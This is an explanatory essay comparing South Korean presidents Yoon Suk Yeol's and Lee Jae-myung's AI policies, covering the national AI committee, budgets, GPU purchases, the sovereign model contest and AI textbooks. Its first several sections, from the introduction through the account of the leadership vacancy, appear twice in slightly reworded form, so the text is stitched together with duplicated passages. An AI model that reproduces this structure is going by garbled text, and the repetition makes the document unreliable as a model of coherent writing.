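# Lee Jae-myung's AI policy compared with Yoon Suk Yeol's

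## What did Lee inherit from Yoon, and how did he change the committee that steers AI policy?

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who became South Korea's president in May 2022, set out his AI agenda in 2024 and lost power before that year ended. Lee Jae-myung, who had led the opposition Democratic Party, took office on 4 June 2025 and made AI the centre of his economic programme. Despite their enmity, Lee kept Yoon's main goal, a place among the world's top three AI powers, and the committee through which the president steers AI policy. He gave the committee wider powers and a full-time vice chair, and he spends far more on AI than Yoon did. He broke with Yoon most clearly over AI textbooks in schools and over whether the public should own part of the earnings from AI.

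### From Yoon to Lee

On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Acting presidents governed until Lee took over, and their interim government continued to make AI policy. Lee won the election of 3 June 2025 and took office the next day, without the usual handover.

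These dates don't cleanly separate Lee's policies from Yoon's, because the Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly throughout Yoon's presidency, and Lee led the party for most of that time. Yoon's ministries could draft laws and budgets but needed Democratic votes to pass them. The clearest example is the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, twelve days after suspending Yoon. Policies attributed to Yoon before June 2025 were therefore often ones that Lee's party had voted for.

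### Yoon's agenda

Yoon's government developed its AI programme over about six months. In April 2024 it launched the AI Strategy High-level Council, a 32-member body with seats for companies such as Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and Naver. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the science and ICT minister co-led the council with Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, and that the ministry already hoped it would lift the country into the top three in AI.

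On 9 April, a day before a parliamentary election, Yoon presented the AI-Semiconductor Initiative. He promised 9.4 trillion won ($6.94 billion) by 2027 and a separate fund of 1.4 trillion won for makers of AI chips, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). South Korea's exports depend heavily on chips, and the government wanted to link AI chips, AI models, hardware and software and concentrate state research on nine technologies. The sources differ on the purpose of the 9.4 trillion won. BusinessLIVE describes it as money for AI in general, while Yoon, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Investment of 9.4 Trillion Won in AI Semiconductors*, limits it to AI chips, so any comparison with Lee's AI budget is loose.

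Yoon had also announced a presidential AI committee that April. At the National AI Committee's first meeting, on 26 September 2024, he set 2027 as the deadline for South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, he argued that third place was worth trying for because experts already counted South Korea among six AI powers, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. That is a weak basis for a target, since there is no agreed ranking to measure it against.

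Lee kept Yoon's goal of making South Korea one of the top three countries in AI. His government's September 2025 list of national policy tasks includes an "AI highway" of computing power and data to reach that goal. The same task calls for a stronger role for the presidential committee (김, 2026, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*).

### The two committees

During the election campaign, Lee promised to strengthen Yoon's committee and personally lead AI policy through it. The decree making these changes took effect on 4 September 2025, and the renamed National AI Strategy Committee started work four days later. Most of the table below comes from the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), which compares the old rules with the new.

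| | National AI Committee (Yoon) | National AI Strategy Committee (Lee) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First met | 26 September 2024 | 8 September 2025 |
| Legal basis | Presidential decree | New presidential decree |
| Chair | The president | The president |
| Remit | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on delivery and results |
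| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | One | Three, with a full-time civilian among them |
| Council of AI officers | None | Vice-ministers and deputy mayors |

The extra seats brought in the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business. Yoon's 45 was probably a maximum, since the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists 30 civilians, ten ministers and two presidential officials, which makes 43 with Yoon. The change in remit matters more than the extra seats. Shin & Kim describe the old committee as concentrating on advice, and expected the new one to decide strategy, coordinate ministries and check whether they had done what they agreed.

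Two of the changes give the committee people to exercise those powers. Lee's full-time vice chair holds the rank of minister, whereas Yeom, the only vice chair under Yoon, did the job while running a university. Each ministry on the committee now also has an AI officer, normally its vice-minister. These officers sit on a council with deputy mayors from local government, and the president picks its chair. The committee therefore has a senior contact in each ministry, which Yoon's version lacked.

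Yoon's committee had five working groups, including one for safety and trust. Lee's had ten by September 2026, covering subjects from science and data to defence and "AI democracy". None of the ten has safety in its title, although there is a separate special committee on security.

### People from industry, and a summer without them

Lee hired from the companies that build Korean AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had run LG's AI research institute, became science and ICT minister in July 2025 and is also a deputy prime minister. He had sat on a presidential AI advisory body under Yoon in 2024. Ha Jung-woo, who had headed the AI Innovation Center in the cloud business of Naver, the country's largest search company, became the first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. Ha had long argued for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country builds and controls itself.

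Then both top coordinating jobs fell vacant. Ha resigned in April 2026 to run for a parliamentary seat in Busan, and lost. Lim Moon-young, the committee's first full-time vice chair, left in May to run in another by-election, and won. Both posts stayed empty until the end of August. In *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, published in the trade daily Electronic Times, 박 (2026) reported that by early August people in industry and universities were openly worried because the government was launching its largest AI projects without the two people meant to direct them.

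Bae stood in as vice chair. On 30 August Lee's office announced a new line-up, with Ha as full-time vice chair and Lee Hae-min as presidential AI secretary. Lee Hae-min is a former Google engineer who led work on the AI Basic Act as a member of the Assembly, according to *AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (이, 2026). On his first day back, Ha credited Bae with keeping the committee's work moving, according to *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"* (최 and 안, 2026). Asked about the committee's shortcomings, he also conceded that urgent tasks had not advanced far enough while the posts were vacant. I would put more weight on the second answer, since it was harder for him to give.

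## What did Lee inherit from Yoon, and how did he change the committee that steers AI policy?

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who became South Korea's president in May 2022, set out his AI agenda in 2024 and lost power before that year ended. Lee Jae-myung, who had led the opposition Democratic Party, took office on 4 June 2025 and made AI the centre of his economic programme. Although the two men were political enemies, Lee kept Yoon's main goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He also kept the committee through which the president steers AI policy, but gave it wider powers and a full-time vice chair. He spends far more on AI than Yoon did, and broke with him most clearly over AI textbooks in schools and whether the public should own part of what AI earns.

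### From Yoon to Lee

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Acting presidents governed from his suspension until Lee took over, and the interim government continued to make AI policy. Lee won the election on 3 June 2025 and took office the next day, without the usual handover.

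These dates do not divide the policies cleanly, because the Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly throughout Yoon's presidency, and Lee led the party for most of that time. Yoon's ministries could draft policies on their own, but laws and budgets needed Democratic votes. The clearest case is the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, twelve days after suspending Yoon. Lee's party had therefore often voted for the policies attributed to Yoon before June 2025.

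### Yoon's agenda

Yoon's programme took shape over about six months. In April 2024 the government launched the AI Strategy High-level Council, a 32-member body with seats for companies such as Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and Naver. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the science and ICT minister led it with Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, and that the ministry already hoped the country would reach the top three.

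On 9 April, a day before a parliamentary election, Yoon presented the AI-Semiconductor Initiative. He promised 9.4 trillion won ($6.94 billion) by 2027 and a separate fund of 1.4 trillion won for makers of AI chips, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). Because chips are a foundation of South Korea's export economy, the government wanted to link AI chips, AI models, hardware and software, and to concentrate state research on nine technologies. The purpose of the 9.4 trillion won is less clear. BusinessLIVE describes it as money for AI in general, while Yoon's own words in The Asia Business Daily's *Investment of 9.4 Trillion Won in AI Semiconductors* confine it to AI chips. The figure can therefore be compared only loosely with Lee's AI budget.

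Yoon had also announced a presidential AI committee that April. It first met, as the National AI Committee, on 26 September 2024, and there Yoon set 2027 as the deadline for South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, he argued that third place was worth a try because experts already counted South Korea among six AI powers, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. That is a weak basis for a target, since there is no agreed ranking to measure it against.

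Lee kept Yoon's goal of making South Korea one of the top three countries in AI. His government's September 2025 list of national policy tasks includes an "AI highway" of computing power and data to reach that goal. The same task calls for a stronger presidential committee (김, 2026, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*).

### The two committees

During the election campaign, Lee promised to strengthen Yoon's committee and personally lead AI policy through it. The decree making these changes took effect on 4 September 2025, and the renamed National AI Strategy Committee started work four days later. Most of the table below comes from *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a comparison by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

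| | National AI Committee (Yoon) | National AI Strategy Committee (Lee) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First met | 26 September 2024 | 8 September 2025 |
| Legal basis | Presidential decree | New presidential decree |
| Chair | The president | The president |
| Remit | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on delivery and results |
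| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice chairs | One | Three, with a full-time civilian among them |
| Council of AI officers | None | Vice-ministers and deputy mayors |

The expanded committee added the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business. (Yoon's 45 members were probably a maximum, since the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists 30 civilians, ten ministers and two presidential officials, which makes 43 with Yoon.) The change in remit matters more. Shin & Kim describe the old committee as focused on advice, and expected the new one to set strategy, coordinate ministries and check whether they had delivered.

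Two of the changes gave the committee people to exercise those powers. Lee's full-time vice chair holds a minister-level post, as The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) notes, whereas Yeom, the only vice chair under Yoon, did the job while running a university. Each ministry on the committee also now has an AI officer, its vice-minister, which gives the committee a senior contact there that Yoon's version lacked. These officers sit with deputy mayors from local government on a council whose chair the president picks.

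Yoon's committee had five working groups, including one for safety and trust. Lee's had ten by September 2026, covering subjects from science and data to defence and "AI democracy". None of the ten has "safety" in its title, although there is a separate special committee on security.

### People from industry, and a summer without them

Lee hired from the companies that build Korean AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had run LG's AI research institute, became science and ICT minister in July 2025 and is also a deputy prime minister. He had sat on a presidential AI advisory body under Yoon in 2024. Ha Jung-woo, who had headed the AI Innovation Center at the internet company Naver's cloud business, became the first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. He was a known advocate of sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country builds and controls itself.

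Then both top coordinating jobs fell vacant. Ha resigned in April 2026 to run for a parliamentary seat in Busan, and lost. Lim Moon-young, the committee's full-time vice chair, left to run in another by-election, and won. Both posts stayed vacant until the end of August. *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026), in the trade daily Electronic Times, reported that by early August people in industry and universities were worried because the government was starting some of its largest AI projects without the two people who were supposed to direct them.

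Bae stood in as vice chair. On 30 August Lee's office announced Ha as full-time vice chair and Lee Hae-min as presidential AI secretary. Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer, had led work on the AI Basic Act as a member of the Assembly, according to *AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (이, 2026).

On his first day back, Ha credited Bae with keeping the committee's work moving while the posts stood empty, according to *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"* (최 and 안, 2026). But he also conceded that tasks needing speed had not advanced far enough in that time, according to the full exchange in *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야"* (최 and 안, 2026). The concession deserves more weight, since Ha had nothing to gain by making it.

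### What each committee produced

Yoon's committee first met 79 days before his suspension. At that meeting, the science minister outlined a national AI strategy, and the chief executive of the chipmaker SK Hynix presented the private sector's investment plans. The committee held its third meeting in February 2025, under the interim government. According to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*, the plans there included an international contest to attract AI talent and the purchase by the first half of 2026 of 18,000 high-performance GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models. These were statements of intent, and the committee had no explicit remit to follow them up.

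Lee's committee has produced one large piece of work, the action plan of February 2026, which is also the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The committee's working groups and task forces met about 100 times in three months to draft it. The plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회·과학기술정보통신부's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has three pillars. The first covers what AI developers need, such as computing, talent and lighter regulation. The second covers industry, public services, the regions, culture and defence. The third covers diplomacy and Lee's AI Universal Basic Society, in which AI's gains help guarantee every citizen's basic rights. The pillars are divided into 12 areas, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline, and the science ministry alone is responsible for 121 of them.

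The plan calls for the science ministry to design a national superintelligence institute by the middle of 2026 and open it by the end of the year, so that the country reaches the top three in AI technology by 2030. (Yoon's target date was 2027.) People can check whether the ministry has done this. Many other recommendations require a ministry to produce a further plan, such as a master plan for data centres, an allocation plan for GPUs, or a strategy for AI in science, and the ministry can meet the deadline by publishing a document. Of the 326 recommendations, 266 are due by the end of December 2026.

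### Have the new powers changed any decision?

The committee has two ways to influence ministries, as Ha explained to 최 and 안. The government's regular evaluation of ministries now takes their AI work into account, and the committee reviews AI spending and gives its opinion while the Ministry of Planning and Budget draws up the budget. The committee can therefore embarrass a ministry or argue against its funding, but it has no veto, and the Ministry of Planning and Budget still decides the budget.

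In September 2025 a battery caught fire at a state data centre in Daejeon and brought down 709 government systems, which took 95 days to restore in full. On 28 September Lee ordered the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems. The committee set up a task force two days later and published its report, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), in February 2026. The committee now receives problems that cut across ministries, but this one came to it on Lee's order, which a president can give without a new decree.

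The committee claims to have done more. Its first-anniversary account, in Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*, credits it with getting Korean-made AI chips into the data-centre part of the three megaprojects, the investment programme that the government announced in June 2026. The account also credits it with incentives for data centres outside the capital region, in a law that takes effect in March 2027. If the committee did secure both, it changed government decisions. But most entries in the list say that a working group "supported" or "formulated" something, and none describes a ministry that had to change its plans.

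The committee used its coordinating power most directly on 6 November 2026, at its third full meeting. Members adopted a common framework for AI legislation and created seven task forces, as 박 (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ministries are to follow the framework, which puts the AI Basic Act at the centre, whenever they write or amend their own laws. The framework is too new to have shaped any laws yet. Ha, not Lee, chaired the meeting, which seems inconsistent with the campaign promise.

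A panel of experts that the Electronic Times convened in May 2026 found the first year's AI policies broadly right, but the headline of the report on the discussion, *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야* (박, 2026), called for a reorganisation of the committee's role. The September 2025 decree was meant to remove barriers between ministries, but in October 2026 Lee Hae-min, chairing the council of AI officers for the first time, said that these barriers still slow good policies, according to *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026).

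The most specific criticism concerns duplicated services. The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for legislators, found three similar state projects: a platform for citizens' complaints, an AI assistant for dealing with public offices, and "AI for All", a free AI service for the whole population. It said "AI for All" also seemed to overlap with the work of a new science ministry unit that hires programmers to build public AI services in-house. According to 서 (2026), in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*, the government presented the plan for that unit to the council of AI officers in March 2026, and the unit opened in July. The council exists to catch such duplication, but it either did not notice the overlap or did not object. The committee takes credit in its anniversary list for speeding up the complaints platform.

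Kim Jang-gyeom, a legislator from Yoon's former party, wants to cut the unit's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won. Kim has a partisan motive, but the Budget Office's findings support his complaint that the government builds AI services itself when it should be coordinating the ministries that already do. An Assembly budget subcommittee put off its decision on 17 November.

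## How do Lee's spending and Korean-built models differ from Yoon's plans?

Lee's government spends far more on AI than Yoon planned to, but mostly on projects that began before Lee took office. In 2027 the science ministry alone will have 9.4 trillion won for AI, as much as Yoon's AI-Semiconductor Initiative promised for the whole period up to that year. The state computing centre, the bulk purchase of GPUs and the contest to build a Korean foundation model (a large model that many applications can run on) all come from plans Lee inherited. He changed the terms on which companies take part, and in 2026 he added a much more expensive project to build a model that can compete with the world's best.

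### State budgets, funds and company money

The largest figures in Korean AI policy are mostly not government spending. Adding up the rows of this table would count some money twice and mix budgets with promises.

| Kind of money | Item | Trillion won | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State budget | AI | 3.3 | 2025 |
| State budget | AI | 10.1 | 2026 |
| State budget | AI and the three megaprojects, as proposed | 21.3 | 2027 |
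| Public and private | Lee's campaign pledge | 100 | Five years |
| Public and private | National Growth Fund | 150, at first 100 | Five years |
| Mainly companies | Investment plan of June 2026 | About 4,700 | None given |
| Companies | San Francisco deals of July 2026 | About 1,300 ($950 billion) | None given |

The first two figures come from 윤's (2026) review of Lee's first year, *'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제*. The AI budget tripled between 2025, when the budget was drafted by Yoon's ministries, and 2026, when it was drafted by Lee's.

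On a narrower definition, AI spending rose by roughly 60% for 2027, rather than doubling again as the table might suggest. The 21.3 trillion won also pays for the three megaprojects in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres, as Lee told the Assembly in November (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget push*, 2026). On that wider definition, the 2026 figure was 10.8 trillion won (박, *821조 슈퍼예산 편성...AI·반도체·청년 미래대응 집중*, 2026). The science ministry's 9.4 trillion won is 57% of all state spending on AI (서, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, 2026), which puts the narrower total at about 16.5 trillion won. The rest of the 21.3 trillion is probably mostly a new 2.6-trillion-won account for the chip industry and 2.1 trillion won for power, water and industrial sites.

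The largest AI item in the proposal was 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model, one that can match the best in the world. Spending on physical AI, such as robots and factory systems, would rise from 0.9 trillion to 3.1 trillion won. The free "AI for All" service would get 250 billion won, enough for about 10 million users a day, according to 서.

Lee's campaign pledge of 100 trillion won had no clear source of funding. In July 2025 The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* named funding as a main constraint on his plans. The government's answer was largely the National Growth Fund. It first planned a fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years, the figure in Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, and raised it to 150 trillion in September 2025. Half is to come from state-guaranteed bonds and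 half from banks, pension funds and companies. The fund mostly lends and invests money that it expects to get back. The government earmarked about 30 trillion won for AI, and the fund also covers batteries, biotechnology and other industries.

In his July 2026 *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, Lee cited 4,700 trillion won as the size of the plan announced the month before. He did not say what period it covers or how it is divided between companies and the state. The state can't be paying most of it, because the sum is more than six times the national budget for 2026. At the 21.3 trillion won proposed for 2027, ten years of state spending on AI and the three megaprojects would cover less than 5% of it. The largest part with named investors is 800 trillion won from Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix for chip factories in and around Gwangju, in the southwest, according to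 The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026).

The San Francisco figure comes from a presidential official, who put the agreements between American technology companies and Korean firms at $950 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). These are business deals and partnerships, and a contract to buy Korean memory chips helps exports but is not an investment in Korean AI. Lee also mentioned "over 20 quadrillion won" in the same speech, but that was the combined market value of the participating companies.

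### A chip boom pays for it

Lee has much more tax money than Yoon had. The government expects national tax revenue to rise by almost half in 2027, from 390 to 584 trillion won, mainly because the chip industry and its employees will pay more. Yoon faced a record tax shortfall in 2023. The gap between their AI budgets therefore reflects memory chip prices as well as their priorities, and Lee's budgets would be hard to sustain if the chip boom ended.

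Lee's and Yoon's priorities differ more clearly in research funding. Yoon complained that "cartels" were sharing out research money, and cut the state research budget from about 31 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* gives Lee slightly too much credit when it says his first budget, which raised research spending by 19.9%, restored what Yoon had cut. That rise, to 35.5 trillion won in 2026, means the 2025 budget was already about 29.6 trillion, so Yoon's own ministries had reversed around two-thirds of the cut. Lee then took the budget well past its old peak. The final figure for 2027 is 39.4 trillion won, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

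In The Asia Business Daily's *Science and Technology Return to the Heart of National Policy*, Kwon Onam, who heads the Korea Federation of Science and Technology Societies, welcomed the increase in science funding but warned that researchers' trust takes much longer to rebuild. Kwon also said that funding should not swing with political cycles.

The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The main dispute was over the Future Response Fund, which sets aside extra tax revenue from chips for future growth, young people and the regions. Yoon's former party, the People Power Party, wanted to repay debt with that money (The Korea Times, 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*). It accepted the fund in return for tighter limits on how far the government can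 change its spending. The parties also cut the fund's project spending for 2027 from 45.4 to 39 trillion won.

*AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that the science ministry kept its full 9.4 trillion won for AI. The 21.3 trillion won figure still comes from the proposal, and the final total may differ somewhat because the new fund helps pay for AI.

### Computing power across the handover

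The National AI Computing Center was a Yoon project. A joint company set up by public and private shareholders was to build the centre, worth 2 trillion won. The interim government began seeking private partners in January 2025, and on 20 February it adopted a wider computing plan, 과학기술정보통신부's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025).

In that plan, the science ministry argued that South Korea had too few AI chips. In 2023 the country had 1,961 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, while Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. Meta had trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in 54 days on some 16,000 H100s. A Korean company had needed 120 days on 512 chips to train a model less than a tenth that size.

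The ministry wanted 18,000 GPUs by mid-2026. It planned to get 10,000 during 2025, mainly for companies, and to put the other 8,000 into a supercomputer for researchers. The figure of 10,000 came from calculating that a company needs about 2,000 chips for half a year to develop its own model, so 10,000 could serve ten companies in a year. The ministry also wanted Korean-made chips to make up half of the new centre by 2030.

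No company wanted to build the centre on the original terms. The public side was to hold 51% of the joint company and could require the private shareholders to buy back its stake, so companies would have carried much of the risk without control. Neither tender drew a bid. The first closed on 30 May 2025 and the second on 13 June, nine days after Lee took office.

In September Lee's government cut the public share to less than 30% and dropped both the buyback clause and the requirement to install Korean chips. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, submitted the only bid in October, with a site in Haenam on the southwest coast. The revised terms require 15,000 GPUs by 2028. Lee got the project moving by giving private companies control of it, which seems somewhat inconsistent with his aim of having citizens share in AI's profits. The government also had little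 room to ask for more because there was only one bidder.

The GPUs arrived before the building. 윤 lists the 13,000 Nvidia GPUs among the Lee government's achievements, but the 1.46 trillion won that bought them came from the first supplementary budget of 2025. The interim government proposed that budget, and the Assembly, where Lee's party held the majority, passed it on 1 May 2025, five weeks before Lee became president. Lee's ministries chose the cloud companies that would buy and run the chips.

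Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised South Korea a further 260,000 GPUs in October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju. About 50,000 were for the state and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. 윤 describes the 260,000 as "secured" at one point and as a promise of priority supply at another. The second description is accurate. Huang's figure is the number of chips Nvidia is willing to sell to Korean buyers over several years, not the number running in Korean data centres.

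The government has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs in 2027. That is about 385 million won each, compared with about 112 million for those bought in 2025. The newer chips cost more partly because they are much more powerful, so the number of GPUs is an increasingly unreliable measure of the country's computing power.

### The contest to build a Korean model

The February 2025 plan also included the forerunner of Lee's model contest, called "World Best LLM" (a large language model, or LLM, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). The ministry would choose a few teams, let each propose its own target, and supply them with data and GPUs. The people it consulted disagreed about how many teams to back. One chief executive predicted that 10,000 GPUs shared among ten companies could produce ten Korean equivalents of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model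 had just startled the industry. The head of a research institute wanted the money to go only to companies likely to succeed.

Lee's government planned to start with several teams, test them at intervals, drop the weakest and give the rest more GPUs. Chang puts the budget at about 530 billion won by 2027. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. All five had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, rather than choose their own goals.

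The first evaluation, in January 2026, removed two teams instead of the expected one. NC AI's score was too low. Naver Cloud, whose former AI head Ha Jung-woo was by then Lee's AI secretary, was removed because its model wasn't independent enough. The model's image-processing component used weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver argued that the component was standard and replaceable, and that it had built the core of the model itself. The ministry held that teams had to train their own weights from the start. Upstage was accused of something more serious, deriving its whole model from a Chinese one, but refuted this by showing its training records in public.

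I think the ministry was right to be strict. The contest is meant to find out whether Korean teams can build a complete model and then build a better one, and a team that borrows a difficult part has not shown that it can. I don't think security was a reason to be strict, because nobody in China can switch off weights that a Korean company has already downloaded.

With three teams left, the ministry added a place for a fourth team and gave it to the start-up Motif Technologies. The four teams had until the end of July 2026 to finish their next models for an evaluation in early August. The ministry planned to pick two finalists around the end of the year. By September it expected a third evaluation in early 2027, after which the contest would probably feed into the new frontier project, according to 서.

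In January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE, the strongest of the Korean-built models, scored 32 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best American models scored about 50, so K-EXAONE was far below 95% of the leaders' performance. It ranked seventh among models whose weights anyone can download, which is respectable for a first attempt. American and Chinese companies have released much stronger models since then, so the score is weak evidence of the gap in late 2026.

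The government prefers a different measure, the number of notable AI models. 윤 reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted five from South Korea, up from one in the previous edition. That put the country third, after the United States with 50 and China with 30. The increase is real progress, but the count doesn't measure how well the models work. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each, so two or three releases can decide third place.

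Judging by its plans, the ministry does not seem to expect the contest alone to close the gap. Critics had pointed out that choosing a winner takes too long and that the early rounds spread GPUs over too many companies, as 서 reports. The frontier project concentrates the GPUs and has 4.6 trillion won in the final 2027 budget, almost nine times the contest's total planned cost. The state will also take a stake in the project and a share of any profits.

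### Is sovereign AI worth the money?

The case for sovereign AI rests partly on security. The science ministry has long argued that South Korea needs a model comparable to the world's best for national security and competitiveness (강, 2026, *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*). Industry figures whom the ministry consulted in early 2025 added that foreign companies build models around their own countries' interests, languages and cultures, and that South Korea could lose its defence and strategic industries to foreign AI. The argument is strongest for defence, where a foreign supplier could withdraw access or see sensitive data, and weaker for ordinary office work, where a Korean company mostly needs a good, cheap model.

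The obvious objection to the frontier project is that its budget is too small. According to Chang, private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in the United States in 2024 and $1.3 billion in South Korea. The state will put 4.6 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into the project in 2027. That is more than twice what all private investors put into Korean AI in 2024, but only about 3% of the American figure, and American spending has grown since. A Korean model could get close to the frontier on that budget if its builders were unusually efficient, as DeepSeek's were, but I doubt it could stay there without similar sums every year.

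The budget does less to attract and keep talent. The frontier project's proposed 4.7 trillion won included 3.85 trillion for GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion, about 0.5 percent of the total, for recruiting and supporting researchers. According to the ministry's February 2025 plan, the starting salary for an AI researcher with a doctorate was 1.26 billion won at one foreign company, three times the 414 million at a Korean one. The Strategist noted that South Korea ranked fourth from last in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at keeping its AI experts. The government is spending 2.1 trillion won on AI education and training for 3.9 million people, but that will not persuade a leading researcher to turn down an offer from California. Kim Kee-eung, who directs a national AI research hub, told 김 that catching up matters but that the government should also support the young researchers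 and students who will develop what comes next.

A model that Korean engineers train from scratch on Nvidia GPUs still depends on Nvidia and on US export policy. Yoon's ministries wanted Korean chips to reduce that dependence, but Lee's government dropped the requirement to install them so that the computing centre would get built. It still supports Korean chip development, and its 2027 proposal gives 547 billion won to research on core semiconductor technology, about a seventh of what the state plans to spend on Nvidia's GPUs that year. In San Francisco, Lee argued that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need Korean memory chips as much as Korean companies need American processors. This gives South Korea some bargaining power, but it is an argument for being a good supplier, and it would hold even if the country never built its own model.

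Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI companies and build as few public chatbots as possible itself, because start-ups with no sales record struggle to win their first contract. Ko also wants the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories.

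## Where did Lee break with Yoon on AI textbooks and public ownership?

Yoon's government planned to be the main buyer of Korean AI digital textbooks, but Lee's party ended that plan in August 2025. Schools may still use the software, but it no longer counts as a textbook, so the state no longer provides it free. Lee also proposed that citizens should own part of an AI company the state helps to build, an idea Yoon's party opposed. The proposal has changed considerably since he took office, and in July 2026 he said the country was still deliberating on how to share AI's gains.

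### A textbook that adapts to each pupil

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education* explains that the software analyses in real time how a pupil is learning and adjusts its feedback. Weaker pupils get extra help, stronger ones get harder material, and teachers can use the results to adapt their lessons.

The education ministry announced in January 2023 that AI textbooks would arrive in 2025. They reached classrooms in March 2025, in English and maths for the third and fourth grades of elementary school, and in English, maths and computing for the first year of middle school and of high school, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025). Yoon's ministry had already trimmed its plans, holding back the textbooks for Korean and home economics and delaying those for social studies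 and science until 2027, according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025).

Yoon's education minister, Lee Ju-ho, defended the textbooks as a way to narrow the gaps between regions and schools at no cost to families. Many South Korean parents pay for expensive private tutoring, and a program that adapts to each pupil might give poorer children some of what richer families buy. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing, one of the developers, told Rest of World that the textbooks could also help pupils who have disabilities, live in rural areas or aren't confident in Korean. The textbook program was Yoon's most direct plan for spreading AI's benefits.

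### One bill, passed twice

The Assembly first voted to strip the textbooks of their status on 26 December 2024, the same day it passed the AI Basic Act. The bill let school principals, rather than the education minister, decide whether to use the textbooks, The Korea Times reported. Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and acting president, vetoed it on 21 January 2025, and the bill failed. But that month the education ministry dropped its plan to make the textbooks compulsory and let each school choose for a year, so the interim government conceded much of what the bill was meant to achieve.

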